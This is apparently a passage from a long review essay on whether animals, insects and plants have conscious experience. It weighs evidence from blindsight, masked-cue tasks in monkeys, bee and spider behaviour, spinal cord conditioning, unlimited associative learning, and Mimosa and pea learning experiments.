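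Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, reply that caution can't explain everything GY did. In one experiment, researchers made his scores equal on both sides by showing him weaker stimuli on his good side. He still reported awareness on 43 per cent of trials on the good side and only 3 per cent on the blind side. He was just as willing to bet money on his blind-side answers, so he knew he was doing well overall, but his high bets on that side were a worse guide to which answers were right. Phillips answers that equal scores don't imply similar experiences. For example, a colour-blind driver can tell that a traffic light means stop by noticing which lamp is lit.

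More recent work gives Phillips some support. In *Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness* (2025), all eight patients reported at least occasionally seeing or otherwise sensing something in the blind area, though four did so on fewer than a tenth of trials. *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness* (2026) notes that blindsight seems to disappear in studies that let patients choose among four answers, from no experience to a clear one, instead of just "seen" or "not seen". Michel and Lau have a good reply to at least some of this evidence. They argue that a vague sense that something happened can't explain how a patient knows which way it moved.

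It now seems doubtful that all of these patients experience nothing on the blind side, but the patient's caution does not fully explain the gap between 43 and 3 per cent. Blindsight is sceptics' favourite model of insect behaviour because if a man can point to a light without seeing it, a bee might fly to a flower in the same way. If Phillips is right, sceptics can no longer use blindsight as that model, though bees might still feel nothing.

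### Monkeys and stars they may not have seen

Showing people with healthy brains a picture too briefly to notice can produce something like blindsight. Ben-Haim, Dal Monte and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling perceptual awareness from nonconscious processing in rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta)*, used this method to compare humans with monkeys. They needed a task in which seeing a stimulus consciously would push behaviour one way and registering it unconsciously would push it the other.

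Ben-Haim and colleagues tested 36 people on one such task. The player looks for a reward in one of two treasure chests on a screen. A star first appears on one side, and the reward is always in the chest on the other side. People who could see the star quickly learned to choose the opposite chest. When the star lasted only 17 or 33 milliseconds and a second image masked it, people said they hadn't seen it and did worse than chance, apparently because the flash drew them to its own side.

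The monkeys behaved similarly. They learned the rule when the star was easy to see, but with the brief star they chose correctly only 43.5 per cent of the time and did not improve over hundreds of trials. They should have been right about half the time if the brief star had no effect on them.

In another version, the cue appeared just before the target and on the opposite side, and the subject had to look at the target as quickly as possible. Both species were faster after a 250-millisecond cue than after a cue that carried no information, but slower after a very brief one. Crump and Birch report in *Separating conscious and unconscious perception in animals* that four macaques and 145 adult humans were tested.

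Ben-Haim and colleagues regard these results as strong support for conscious awareness in monkeys. But a longer cue is also a stronger signal, so it may be easier to learn from whether or not the monkey is conscious of it. The researchers checked this in humans by telling some participants, partway through, that there were brief cues. Many of them then began to see the cues and did almost as well as people who had seen long ones, although the cues were no stronger than before. Researchers can't tell monkeys about the cues, but Crump and Birch think it reasonable to assume that the human result also holds for macaques, because their brains are so similar to ours. They wouldn't make the same assumption for bees.

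In *Animal consciousness: Should a new behavioral correlate in monkeys persuade agnostics?*, Hampton (2021) raises two further objections. First, the researchers called their result a double dissociation, which normally means that two manipulations have complementary effects on two outcomes, but they varied only the length of the cue and used a single kind of task. Second, he questions why looking away from a star would require consciousness when people can learn grammars and complex movements unconsciously. Without a theory of what consciousness does for cognition, he sees the result as little more than another parallel between humans and monkeys.

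Gutfreund (2024), in *Neuroscience of animal consciousness*, thinks the argument is circular. The task counts as a test of awareness because of what humans report, so using it on animals assumes that an animal that responds like a human also feels like one, which is what the test was supposed to show. "Circular" seems too strong to me, since the human results could have come out differently. If people who denied seeing the star had learned the rule anyway, the monkeys' success with the long star would not have been evidence of awareness.

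The argument still depends on the premise that awareness and learning go together in monkeys as they do in humans, and the experiment can't establish that premise.

### The facilitation hypothesis

Birch (2020), in *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, suggests a modest version of the theory that Hampton asks for. His facilitation hypothesis is that, all else being equal, perceiving a stimulus consciously makes a cluster of cognitive abilities easier to use on that stimulus than perceiving it unconsciously would. The hypothesis leaves open why this happens, so supporters of most rival theories of consciousness can accept it, but it excludes the view that conscious perception makes no difference to cognition.

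Birch proposes three kinds of learning as candidates for the cluster. The first is linking two events across a gap in time. The second is rapid reversal learning, in which the subject learns a rule and then quickly learns its opposite. In an experiment by Eoin Travers and colleagues, arrowheads on a screen predicted where a target would appear, and the experimenters reversed the relation partway through. People who saw the arrowheads adjusted within 100 trials. When a second image masked the arrowheads, people still tended to respond in the direction the arrowheads pointed, but did not adjust to the reversal. The third is learning that connects different senses, for which Birch considers the human evidence inconclusive.

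Finding one of these abilities in a bee would prove little, because a critic could say that bees manage it without consciousness. Birch therefore proposes looking for the whole cluster of abilities and then trying to disable them together. A researcher could flash a colour so briefly that bees stop learning reversals about it. If the same flash also stops them linking the colour to a smell or to a later event, but leaves simpler learning intact, the affected abilities probably depend on one process, as they seem to in humans. Crump and Birch would gradually lengthen the flash and check whether performance jumped at the same duration in every task, for example at about 50 milliseconds.

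Findings like those on monkeys could become markers in this way. Birch compares the abilities to symptoms, which are better evidence of a disease when several occur together. Bees are clearly capable of rapid reversal learning. They can also transfer patterns between senses. Bumblebees that had learned to find sugar at a cross-shaped pattern of scent later preferred a visible cross. But by 2020 nobody had tested whether masking would switch these abilities off in bees, and in 2026 Tamietto and colleagues were still proposing ways to adapt such tests to insects.

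Even a perfect result would not persuade Gutfreund, because bees might have the shared process without feeling it. But the sceptic would have to explain why a process that affects the same abilities in the same way comes with experience in one animal and not the other.

### Spiders that plan a detour

Jumping spiders of the subfamily Spartaeinae hunt other spiders, and often have to take a roundabout route to reach them. In *Araneophagic jumping spiders discriminate between detour routes that do and do not lead to prey* (1997), Tarsitano and Jackson tested whether the hunters choose their route in advance. From a raised starting point, a spider could see its prey and two routes, only one of which led to it. To take either route, the spider first had to climb down, and it lost sight of the prey on the way. The spiders took the right route more often than the wrong one.

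Cross and Jackson reported similar results for 15 species in *The execution of planned detours by spider-eating predators* (2016). Some spiders had to walk past the start of the wrong walkway to reach the right one when they could no longer see the prey.

Something the spiders picked up at the start must have guided them later. This is more than reacting to present conditions, which is all Adams thinks plants and bacteria can do, but how much more is less clear. Tarsitano and Andrew found in 1999 that spiders began by looking along both routes and ended by looking mostly along the complete one. A spider might therefore choose well by heading for the route it looked at last, without comparing two imagined journeys.

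Behaviour that looks like foresight can have a simpler mechanism. Some amoebas and human cancer cells find their way through mazes, and *Debunking a myth* (Mallatt, Blatt and colleagues, 2020) describes experiments by Luke Tweedy and colleagues showing that they do this by breaking down the attractive chemical around them and following the gradient this creates. The cells need no memory of the maze, whereas the spiders have to retain something about the route.

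We can infer experience from the detour only if retaining and using information about something out of sight requires experience. In humans, this ability usually comes with experience, but perhaps not always. In a 2011 study that Gutfreund cites, David Soto and colleagues found that people could compare a pattern they denied seeing with one that appeared after a delay. Phillips's worry about cautious answers applies here too. Still, it would be rash to treat the spider's memory as a marker of experience before researchers know whether conscious perception makes such memory easier in humans.

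### Bumblebees that solve new problems

In June 2026, Akshaye Bhambore, Olli Loukola and colleagues published a study in *Science* in which bumblebees had to roll a ball to the right place to reach a flower with a reward. The University of Oulu's *Bumble bees show spontaneous problem-solving in study published in Science* (2026) presents the result as evidence that tiny brains can find flexible solutions to new problems. Smithsonian Magazine's *Bumblebees can solve problems on the fly* reports that 16 of the 22 bees analysed passed the test.

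The successful bees had not faced the problem before, but they were familiar with its parts. According to the press release reproduced in Plawiuk (2026), *Make a beeline for it*, bees that already knew both the flower and the ball did better than bees that knew only one or neither. The researchers then hid the flower behind barriers. In a further condition, they let bees explore the arena before choosing between two places to roll the ball. Most of the successful bees went to the correct place without trying the wrong one, so they had not found the answer by trial and error during the test. However, some bees rolled the ball even when there was no reward.

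In *Can bees stop doing stuff, please?*, Raihani points out that bees without the earlier training never solved the problem. She thinks the others relied on a learned association between moving a ball and getting food, and could not have reasoned their way to the solution without it. That would explain why a bee pushes the ball at all, but not why it pushes the ball towards a flower it can't see. To do that, the bee must also remember where the flower is. Adams and Garrison might have to count a bee that combines the association and the memory in a new situation as acting for a reason, even if each part is simple.

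Smithsonian Magazine quotes Lars Chittka, who studies bee behaviour and was not involved in the experiment, calling it "the clearest demonstration yet" that bees know what is at stake. "Know" could mean that the bee has and uses the information, which the experiment supports, or that the bee is aware of what it is doing. One person cited by the news outlet KION cautions that the result does not show humanlike reasoning or consciousness.

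Bumblebees also learn by watching each other. In a 2017 experiment by Loukola and colleagues, bees watched a trained bee roll a ball to the centre of a platform to get sugar. The trained bee always used the furthest of three balls, because the experimenters had fixed the other two in place. When all three could move, the observers mostly used the nearest. They had learned what the ball was for and were not simply copying the other bee's path.

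Alice Bridges and colleagues went further in 2024 with a box that took two steps to open and gave a reward only after the second. Bees failed to open it alone, and the experimenters could train demonstrators only by adding a temporary reward for the first step. Yet a third of the bees that watched these demonstrators learned to open the box without getting that extra reward. Other insects also learn from each other. Chittka and Rossi note that female fruit flies copy each other's preferences in mates.

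A human who learned the box this way would probably think about what the demonstrator was trying to do, but a bee might be drawn to the parts of the box where another bee has been active and learn the rest by handling them. The experiments show that bees can learn a sequence from other bees, but not whether they understand another bee's goal. Even understanding a goal would be evidence of experience only if we also assume that such understanding is easier, or only possible, with conscious perception.

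The most impressive feats may not be the best evidence of experience. Birch's three candidate markers include reversal learning, but not solving a new problem or copying a demonstrator, which seem more impressive. A marker must be connected with experience in humans, and the cleverness of a behaviour does not establish that connection.

Tamietto and colleagues try to supply the connection by comparing bees with blindsight patients. Bees can recognise by sight an object they have only touched, and can learn abstract relations between shapes. Blindsight patients tend to fail at tasks like these. The researchers predict that bees will also be able to tell apart Efron figures, rectangles that differ only in their proportions, which these patients can't do. Bees can also tell groups apart by number when the arrangement, colour or shape of the items changes, and the researchers predict that the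 patients will fail at this. Nobody had yet run either test.

The comparison assumes that bees need conscious vision for the same tasks that people do. But people with blindsight have lost a part of the brain that their vision relied on, whereas a bee's visual system is intact and never had a cortex, so it might do more without consciousness than a damaged human one can. The comparison does weaken the claim that bees are just like people with blindsight, but it is less convincing as evidence that they see consciously.

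### Feeling without much thought

An organism might also feel a great deal while thinking very little. Mallatt and colleagues say that phenomenal consciousness requires no reflection, memory of past episodes or higher thought. A creature whose only experience was feeling too hot or too cold would have it. Birch's markers are all cognitive abilities, so they would not detect such a creature. Failing to find them in a simple animal is therefore weak evidence that it feels nothing.

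Clear human cases are hard to find. *The Relation Between Subjective and Objective Measures of Visual Awareness* describes a study by Garric and colleagues of 17 patients with damage to the visual areas of the brain. Four could not identify what they were shown, but their ratings of what they felt or saw still differed between trials with a stimulus and trials without one. Three of the four did no better than chance when they had to say outright whether there was a target. This condition, "blindsense", looks like the reverse of blindsight. But the patients could use their sensations to give a rating, so some information was reaching whatever produced their answers.

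A more drastic case is hydranencephaly, in which children are born with most of the cortex missing or severely damaged. Merker collected their carers' accounts and argued that the children have experiences, because they turned towards things, seemed to recognise people and responded emotionally to their brothers and sisters. He concluded that the midbrain, a much older part of the brain, is enough for experience.

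Birch finds this evidence weak. The children keep varying amounts of cortex, which might produce their behaviour, and whether that behaviour shows experience is what is in dispute. Blindsight is also a problem for Merker, since the patients have a working midbrain yet say they see nothing on the blind side. This objection assumes that their reports are accurate. If Phillips is right that they have faint visual experiences, blindsight no longer counts against Merker, although those experiences could still depend on the patients' remaining cortex.

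## Can an organism learn without experiencing anything?

All three of Birch's candidate markers of experience are kinds of learning. But a rat's spinal cord can learn even after surgeons have cut it off from the brain, and few people think that a severed spinal cord feels anything. Some kinds of learning in a bee would therefore be better evidence of experience than others.

### From habituation to revaluation

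A dog that moves to a house beside a railway soon stops pricking up its ears at every train, which is called habituation. If a firework then goes off next to it, the dog may jump at noises it used to ignore, which is called sensitisation. In both cases the strength of the dog's response to a stimulus changes, but the dog need not have connected that stimulus with anything else.

In classical conditioning, an animal learns to connect two events. At first, the physiologist Ivan Pavlov's dogs salivated at food but not at a bell. After the bell had rung before enough meals, they salivated at the bell alone. Psychologists call this delay conditioning if the bell is still ringing when the food arrives. They call it trace conditioning if the bell stops some time before the food arrives, because the dog has to retain some trace of the bell until then.

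In operant learning, an animal learns from the consequences of its own behaviour. A dog that accidentally knocks a latch open and finds food behind the door will open the latch more often from then on.

Some animals can build on what they have already learned. A dog that has learned to salivate at a bell may begin to salivate at a light that regularly comes before the bell, although the light has never come with food. This is second-order conditioning, and in principle the chain can keep growing.

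Revaluation happens when an outcome becomes better or worse for the animal. Suppose the dog eats the same food somewhere else and falls ill. It will go on opening the latch for a while if doing so is just a habit, but should stop straight away if it has learned that the latch leads to that particular food. Psychologists often treat this response to revaluation as the test of whether behaviour is directed at a goal.

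### A spinal cord that learns

Mallatt and colleagues argue that classical conditioning needs no experience, because a spinal cord can do it. They describe an experiment in which Joynes and Grau cut rats' spinal cords in the upper chest a day before training. After the cut, a rat's tail still flicks away from heat, but one sort of shock to the tail dulls this reflex. Joynes and Grau gave the rats a mild shock to the leg just before each tail shock. Eventually the leg shock alone made the tail slower to flick, so the cord had connected the two shocks without the brain.

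Grau and colleagues found a limited form of operant learning too. They hung each rat's hind leg over a salt solution, with an electrode on the paw. Whenever the leg drooped enough for the electrode to touch the solution, the contact completed a circuit and a shock made the leg lift. Over time, the rats kept the leg up for longer.

The shocks alone do not explain this. *Updating perspectives on spinal cord function* describes pairs of rats in which the partner received every shock at the same moment as the first rat, regardless of the partner's own leg position. The partners' legs did not stay up for longer. *Central nociceptive sensitization vs. spinal cord training* reports that the partners still failed to learn the response when the experimenters later gave them control over the shocks.

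Still, the leg only learns to do more of what it already does when shocked. Mason and Lavery (2022), in *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, distinguish this from learning an arbitrary action, one that isn't part of the animal's unlearned behavior, such as a rat pressing a lever. Nobody has shown that a spinal cord can learn an arbitrary action.

The argument depends on the premise that an isolated spinal cord has no experiences. Mallatt and colleagues adopt this as the dominant view without defending it at length. People with severed cords do report feeling nothing below the injury, but this does not prove the premise, because a cord that had experiences of its own could not report them. Rejecting the premise, however, means accepting that a paralysed patient might have a second subject of experience in the lower back, feeling shocks that the patient does not feel. The premise implies that animals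 with brains need them to have experiences, but it leaves open whether an animal that never had a brain could have experiences in some other way.

Mason and Lavery collect similar findings from mammals and birds that have lost large parts of their brains. Cats with neither a forebrain nor a midbrain learned that one tone predicted a shock and another did not. When the experimenters swapped the tones, the cats slowly learned the reverse. Even Merker, who thinks the midbrain is enough for experience, would have no obvious reason to think these cats felt anything. This is awkward for Birch's proposal, which counts *rapid* reversal learning as a marker of experience, because the marker differs from what these cats did only in speed.

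### Do people have to notice what they learn?

The best-known evidence that some conditioning requires consciousness comes from people learning to blink. Clark and Squire (1998), in *Classical-Conditioning and Brain Systems*, played people a tone and then blew a puff of air at the eye. After enough repetitions, people may start to blink at the tone, before the puff arrives. When the tone was still on as the puff came, people learned equally well whether or not they had noticed that the tone predicted the puff. When there was a gap between the two, only those who had noticed learned to blink in time. Patients with amnesia caused by damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in remembering events, failed to learn when there was a gap but otherwise learned normally.

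In a second study, *Human Eyeblink Classical Conditioning* (1999), Clark and Squire tried to control which participants noticed the pattern by explaining it to some beforehand and giving others a distracting task. They again concluded that trace conditioning needs awareness and delay conditioning does not.

In these experiments, "awareness" means realising that the tone predicted the puff, which *In the Blink of an Eye* calls contingency awareness. Participants who lacked it still heard the tone and felt the puff. An animal could presumably have plenty of experiences without ever realising that one event predicts another. The experiments also do not show what would happen if people failed to hear the tone at all. Even so, *Fishnition* reports that several researchers have used Clark and Squire's conclusion to argue that honeybees and fruit flies are conscious, since they too are capable of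 trace conditioning.

The result has other possible explanations. Someone who has worked out the pattern may blink on purpose, and *Learning and Timing of Voluntary Blink Responses Match Eyeblink Conditioning* finds that deliberate blinks can look like conditioned ones. Attention may also matter more than awareness. Gottlieb (2024), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the Theory-Light Approach to Non-human Consciousness*, describes a later version of the experiment in which some people had to predict the puff and others their own blinks. Only the first group learned, presumably because the others were attending to their eyelids.

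Researchers have also reported trace conditioning in people who seem to be unconscious, such as sleepers and patients in a vegetative state, and in people given masked stimuli. None of these cases is decisive, because a sleeper may be dreaming and some vegetative patients may be more aware than they look. But they make trace conditioning a weaker marker of consciousness than it seemed in 1998.

The evidence that people learn simple associations without noticing them has weakened. Mertens and Engelhard (2020), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for unaware fear conditioning*, examined 41 studies of whether people can learn to fear a signal without knowing what it predicts. They found methodological problems in 39 of them, along with signs that positive results were more likely to be published, and concluded that there was no convincing evidence for such learning. Questionnaires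 can miss some of what participants know. *Fear conditioning of SCR but not the startle reflex requires conscious discrimination* cites an earlier positive study in which 6 of 10 supposedly unaware participants had some idea of the pattern.

In *Contingency awareness shapes neural responses in fear conditioning*, Pavlov, Menger and colleagues (2026) avoided some of these problems by recording brain activity during the learning. Participants sat with their eyes closed and heard words, each followed by a vibration on one hand and then a sound. At first, animal words were paired with one hand and clothing words with the other. Later, half the trials broke this rule, and a loud noise always followed when they did. Interviews afterwards showed that 50 people had noticed this link and 31 had not. Only the first group's brain activity showed that they were anticipating the noise. They had also shown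 stronger signs of attention before the noises began, which again suggests that attention comes first.

But neither the word nor the vibration predicted the noise on its own, so participants had to combine them, which is much harder than learning that a bell means food. As in Clark and Squire's work, the unaware group had also heard every word. Hiding the stimulus is a more direct test of whether learning requires experience of it. *Rapid Unconscious Acquisition of Conditioned Fear with Low-Spatial-Frequency but Emotionally Neutral Stimuli* reports that people's skin and pupils came to respond to masked images that predicted something unpleasant. This suggests people can learn at least a simple association with a stimulus they do not consciously see.

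Even if this finding fails to hold up, and adult humans never learn simple associations unconsciously, classical conditioning would still be a poor marker of experience in other animals. Spinal cords can be conditioned, and Mallatt and colleagues note that in the sea slug *Aplysia*, changes in the connections between neurons in a simple reflex are enough to explain conditioning. People may usually notice what they are learning because they notice a lot of things, not because this kind of learning depends on noticing.

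### Unlimited associative learning

Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka accept that simple conditioning can happen without experience. In their 2019 book *The Evolution of the Sensitive Soul*, they argue that a more powerful kind of learning can't. Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*, give it five components:

1. The animal can learn about a compound of features, such as a black-and-yellow thing that buzzes and has a particular smell.
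2. It can learn about stimuli that are new to it and do not already trigger a reflex.
3. It is capable of second-order conditioning, so it can build long chains of associations.
4. It can connect events across a gap in time.
5. It can quickly change the value it gives to a stimulus or an action.

"Unlimited" means there are far more possible associations than any animal could form in its lifetime. The five components are supposed to support one another. For instance, an animal comparing two complicated patterns has to remember the first while it examines the second, and that memory also helps it bridge a gap in time.

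Ginsburg and Jablonka borrowed their method from research on the origin of life. Biologists do not agree on what life is, but most accept that anything with a boundary, a metabolism, growth, reproduction and a few other features is alive. The chemist Tibor Gánti looked for a single trait that required all of these, and chose unlimited heredity, the capacity to produce lineages that vary in an open-ended way. Anyone who found unlimited heredity on another planet could conclude that life had evolved there without first defining life. Such a trait is called a transition marker because it shows that a major evolutionary transition is complete.

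For consciousness, Birch and colleagues list eight capacities:

- making information available throughout the animal
- combining features into whole objects
- attending selectively
- representing the world and the body
- integrating information over time
- evaluating things as good or bad
- acting with a body
- distinguishing oneself from everything else

Their argument is then:

1. Any living organism with all eight capacities has experiences.
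2. Unlimited associative learning could not have evolved in an organism that lacked any of the eight.
3. Therefore, any living organism that evolved this kind of learning has experiences.

In the most recent statement of the theory, Jablonka and Ginsburg (2025) say that the processes underlying the eight capacities *constitute* minimal experience. This kind of learning is a sign that those processes are present, not a definition of consciousness. An animal that cannot learn in this way may still have experiences, so the learning is evidence for consciousness, but its absence is not evidence against it.

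Birch and colleagues attribute this learning to most vertebrates, some arthropods (including honeybees and fruit flies), and octopuses, squid and cuttlefish. They tentatively exclude sea slugs, segmented worms and roundworms. If they are right, experience probably evolved three times, beginning more than 500 million years ago.

These attributions go beyond the experiments. Honeybees can learn about new compound patterns by sight and can do second-order conditioning with smells. The theory requires second-order conditioning with new compound stimuli. In *In Search of the Origins of Consciousness*, a review he wrote before joining the other two on these papers, Birch (2019) points out that nobody had tested whether bees can do this. Even in rats, researchers had tested the components separately. A bee might have one mechanism for sights and another for smells, neither of which can do both kinds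 of learning.

### Does unlimited associative learning require experience?

Nobody has tested this properly, even in humans. Birch and colleagues predict that people who do not consciously perceive a stimulus will be unable to learn about it in these advanced ways, though simpler conditioning may survive. Birch's review mentions an experiment in which people learned to fear pictures that appeared too briefly to see. This comes close to a counterexample because the pictures were new and compound, but nobody went on to try second-order conditioning. That may be difficult, because the test requires people, who can report what they saw, and *Higher-Order Conditioning* reports that researchers have demonstrated second-order conditioning many times in animals but only rarely in people.

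Clark and Squire's amnesic patients present another difficulty. Birch and colleagues say that experience of a stimulus and its availability for this kind of learning should "come and go together". The patients presumably heard the tone, but could not learn about it across a gap. A defender of the claim could reply that the tone reached the right mechanisms and the damage affected only what happened next. Either way, the patients show why an animal's failure at trace conditioning would be weak evidence that it has no experience.

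Philosophers have mostly attacked the first premise. Higher-order theorists deny that the eight capacities are enough, because they think an organism also has to represent its own mental states. Christopher Masciari and Peter Carruthers grant that humans have all eight, but say that nobody agrees how far each one can be simplified before experience disappears. In *The learning-consciousness connection* (2021), Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka reply that a person can lose language, rational planning and inner speech and still have experience. For example, people who lost their language and later recovered it have described what they experienced in the meantime.

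That is a good reason to think language isn't necessary. But those patients still had a human brain, whereas a fruit fly has simpler versions of all eight capacities at once, so the reply does not show that the simplest versions would be enough.

Irvine (2021), in *Assessing unlimited associative learning as a transition marker*, doubts the second premise. She thinks some components merely restate the capacities they are supposed to reveal. Learning about compounds, for example, directly tests whether an animal can combine features. She also thinks learning is a poor guide to other capacities on the list, such as controlling a moving body in space, for which biologists have better tests. Birch and colleagues answer that an animal might experience smells and touches without any elaborate model of space. Their answer seems right, but it makes spatial control less important to experience without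 showing that learning depends on spatial control.

Gottlieb objects that trace conditioning is evidence of experience on only a few theories of consciousness. It is relevant on Baars's global workspace theory if it requires information to be widely available in the brain. But on recurrent processing theory, experience depends on signals passing back and forth within sensory areas, not on wide availability. Gottlieb reports that fruit flies can connect a sight with an event up to 20 seconds later, yet higher-order theories would not count them as conscious.

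Gottlieb's objection depends partly on a demanding notion of evidence. For learning to be evidence of experience, he requires a high probability that an animal that learns in this way is conscious, and also an explanatory connection between the two. High probability is not enough on its own, because a man who takes his wife's contraceptive pills is very unlikely to become pregnant, but the pills are not the reason. A marker, however, only has to raise the probability of experience. Learning could do that even if neither explains the other, as long as the two tend to occur in the same animals, though we would need some reason to expect that they do.

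### Learning new actions

Todd Feinberg and Jon Mallatt use a different criterion but arrive at much the same candidates: vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods. Mallatt and colleagues divide basic experience into two types and look for separate evidence of each. They take an advanced capacity for operant learning from rewards and punishments as evidence of good and bad feelings, and neural maps of the surroundings as evidence of experiences of the world, such as seeing a landscape. In principle, an animal could meet one condition without the other.

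The spinal cord that keeps a leg raised does not meet this criterion, because it has learned only one kind of response and cannot vary it. A rat that learns to press a lever with whichever paw is free would come much closer to meeting it. The criterion has an advantage over unlimited associative learning for anyone interested in sentience in the narrow sense, because it concerns rewards and punishments directly.

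It is not yet clear that advanced operant learning requires feeling. Mason and Lavery found little sign of such learning in spinal cords or in animals without a cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain. Rats without a cerebrum did not learn to escape water by climbing onto a platform, while rats that had lost only its outer layer, the cortex, did. However, animals with such severe injuries produce little varied behaviour for an experimenter to reward, so they may fail for reasons unrelated to feeling.

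The evidence from people is mixed. In some experiments, participants learned to press a button after masked images that signalled a chance to win money, and not after images that signalled a loss. Other researchers could not replicate this, and *Awareness is required for autonomic performance monitoring in instrumental learning* found no learning when people did not see the cues. The participants who did learn already knew they were supposed to press a button and only had to learn when, whereas Feinberg and Mallatt's criterion is about learning what to do.

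### How much each kind of learning counts

Learning is good evidence of experience only if it is much more common in species that have experiences than in those that don't. Suppose, with invented figures, that 95 per cent of species with experiences are capable of classical conditioning, and so are 90 per cent of those without. Someone who initially thought an animal 50 per cent likely to have experiences should raise that estimate only to about 51 per cent after finding that it can be conditioned. If instead 60 per cent of species with experiences could learn new actions flexibly, compared with 10 per cent of those without, finding this ability would raise the probability from 50 to about 86 per cent. Failing to find it would lower the probability only to about 31 per cent.

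If spinal cords feel nothing, then habituation, sensitisation, simple conditioning and limited operant learning are not evidence of experience, because a spinal cord is capable of all four. Trace conditioning should be somewhat better evidence, particularly over long gaps, but the results from sleepers and masked stimuli make it unsafe to rely on alone. Second-order conditioning, rapid revaluation and the learning of arbitrary actions are better evidence, and the case would be stronger still for an animal that could do all of them with new compound stimuli. These abilities are some evidence of experience because nobody has clearly demonstrated them without it, though they would be stronger evidence if researchers had tried harder to do so.

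Mason and Lavery suggest a way to test whether people can learn new actions from rewards they don't feel. An experimenter could give people a lever, a button and a switch with almost no instructions. Using one would bring a reward too faint to notice, another an equally faint punishment, and the third nothing. If people gradually came to prefer the rewarded control without feeling the reward, learning new actions would be much weaker evidence of feeling. If they never did, but learned easily once they could feel the reward, a bee's learning to pull a string for sugar would be stronger evidence that it has feelings than it is now.

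## Have plants and single cells been shown to learn?

Unlike a severed spinal cord, which has neurons but no brain, plants, slime moulds and single cells have no neurons. Researchers have reported habituation in all three, and conditioning in some plants and cells. Critics mostly doubt that this is learning, because fatigue, stray light or the after-effects of stress can produce very similar behaviour.

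### *Mimosa* plants that stop closing their leaves

*G. T. Fechner (1848)* recounts the German scientist Gustav Fechner's observation that *Mimosa* reacts more slowly the more often it is disturbed. *Experience teaches plants to learn faster and forget slower* (Gagliano, Renton and colleagues, 2014) describes the best-known modern test. The researchers slid 56 potted plants, half in dim light and half in bright light, down a rail so that each fell 15 centimetres onto foam. Each plant went through seven rounds of 60 drops in one day. At first the leaves folded when the pot landed. After four to six drops they began to reopen, and in later rounds they stopped closing.

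The plants in dim light habituated faster. Gagliano and colleagues had expected this, because closed leaves can cut a *Mimosa* plant's photosynthesis by up to 40 per cent, and that loss is more harmful to a plant that already gets little light.

To test whether the leaves were just worn out, the researchers shook each plant for five seconds immediately after the last round. The leaves closed, so the plants could still move them. Ten minutes later, the researchers gave the plants another round of drops, and by the end of it the leaves were open again.

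In a 2017 commentary, Biegler argued that this was insufficient evidence of habituation and suspected that the plants were exhausted. In *Plants learn and remember* (2017), Gagliano, Abramson and Depczynski replied that exhausted plants could not have closed their leaves when shaken. They added that they had never set out to test every criterion for habituation, and that Biegler had offered no new data.

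The response to shaking shows that the plants were not completely exhausted, but partial fatigue is harder to rule out. Five seconds of violent shaking may be a much stronger stimulus than one short fall. Both would close the leaves of a rested plant, while a tired plant might respond only to the stronger one. An older experiment described in *Learning in Plants* has the same weakness. *Mimosa* leaflets that had stopped responding to drops of water still closed when touched by a finger, but a finger presumably presses harder. A reverse test, in which plants are habituated to shaking and then dropped, would help. If they closed their leaves at the drop, the weaker stimulus, fatigue could not explain why they had ignored the shaking.

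The shaking test also did not show dishabituation, in which a different stimulus restores the response to the original one. Dishabituation is one of the ten standard hallmarks of habituation, which Nishi, Tero and colleagues (2026) list in *Mathematical modeling for a primitive form of habituation in an amoeba*. Gagliano and colleagues used the term for their test, but the plants went back to ignoring the drops. The test showed a different hallmark, that the loss of response is specific to one stimulus.

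Two studies from Costa Rica give mixed evidence on whether fatigue explains why plants respond less to repeated touch. *Memory and habituation to harmful and non-harmful stimuli* (2021) reports that wild *Mimosa* plants habituated to very light touches but not to simulated leaf damage. If repeated closing exhausted the leaves, responses to simulated damage should have stopped too. *Mechanisms and Plasticity in Leaves and Leaflets in a Creeping Legume* found that when researchers repeatedly touched the joint at the base of the leaf stalk, the stalk moved much less from the second touch onwards, and attributes this to mechanical exhaustion. Fatigue may therefore explain the decline in the stalk's drooping but not in the leaflets' folding.

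Gagliano and colleagues also claimed that the plants remembered their training. Six days later, after another 60 drops, the leaves of plants in dim light were as far open as at the end of training, while those of plants in bright light were somewhat less open. But the researchers measured the leaves only after all 60 drops, and even an untrained plant starts to reopen its leaves after about five drops. They accepted that the plants might have habituated again rather than remembered, although some now reopened their leaves after only two or three drops.

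The most striking claim is that the memory lasts for a month. The researchers moved trained plants from dim light to bright light or the reverse, then tested them again after 28 undisturbed days. The plants now in bright light did about as well as at the end of their training, but their score was statistically indistinguishable from their score in the first round of drops. The plants now in dim light had improved on both earlier scores, but dim light helps untrained plants to habituate too. Gagliano and colleagues argued that the responses were stronger and more uniform than during the first training, which they thought ruled out fresh learning. However, the plants were also a month older, and the untrained comparison plants received only one drop, when giving them all 60 would have been a fairer test.

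The wild plants in Costa Rica habituated faster if they had received the same touches 15 days earlier, which is some independent evidence of memory. *Mimosa* probably habituates, but the evidence that it remembers for a month is weak.

A study of plant roots, *Long-term root electrotropism reveals habituation and hysteresis*, had a better control for fatigue. It found that roots in an electric field turn towards the negative electrode, but the response weakens after about three hours. When the researchers reversed the field after 17 hours, the roots immediately turned towards the new negative electrode. The two fields were equally strong, so a stronger stimulus cannot explain the renewed response. However, the field was continuous, whereas the standard definition of habituation refers to a repeated stimulus.

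### Peas in a maze

*Learning by Association in Plants* (Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues, 2016) reported classical conditioning in pea seedlings. Each seedling grew in the dark at the bottom of a Y-shaped tube. Three times a day for three days, a small fan blew down one arm of the tube for 90 minutes. An hour after the fan started, a blue light came on for an hour. The light was always in the same arm as the fan for some seedlings, and always in the opposite arm for others. The researchers kept changing which arm had the light, so only the fan's position predicted where the light would appear next.

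By the fourth day, the seedlings had almost reached the fork. Nineteen of them spent that day undisturbed in the dark, and all 19 grew into the arm where the light had last shone. The other 26 had the fan but no light, with the fan placed so that it predicted light in the other arm. If they had learned nothing, they should also have grown into the arm where the light had last shone. But 8 of the 13 trained with the fan and light in the same arm grew towards the fan, and 9 of the 13 trained with them in opposite arms grew away from it.

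Using two groups was a good precaution, because if peas simply grew toward or away from moving air, both groups would have grown the same way relative to the fan. In a preliminary test with lights in both arms, the fan had not affected which way seedlings grew.

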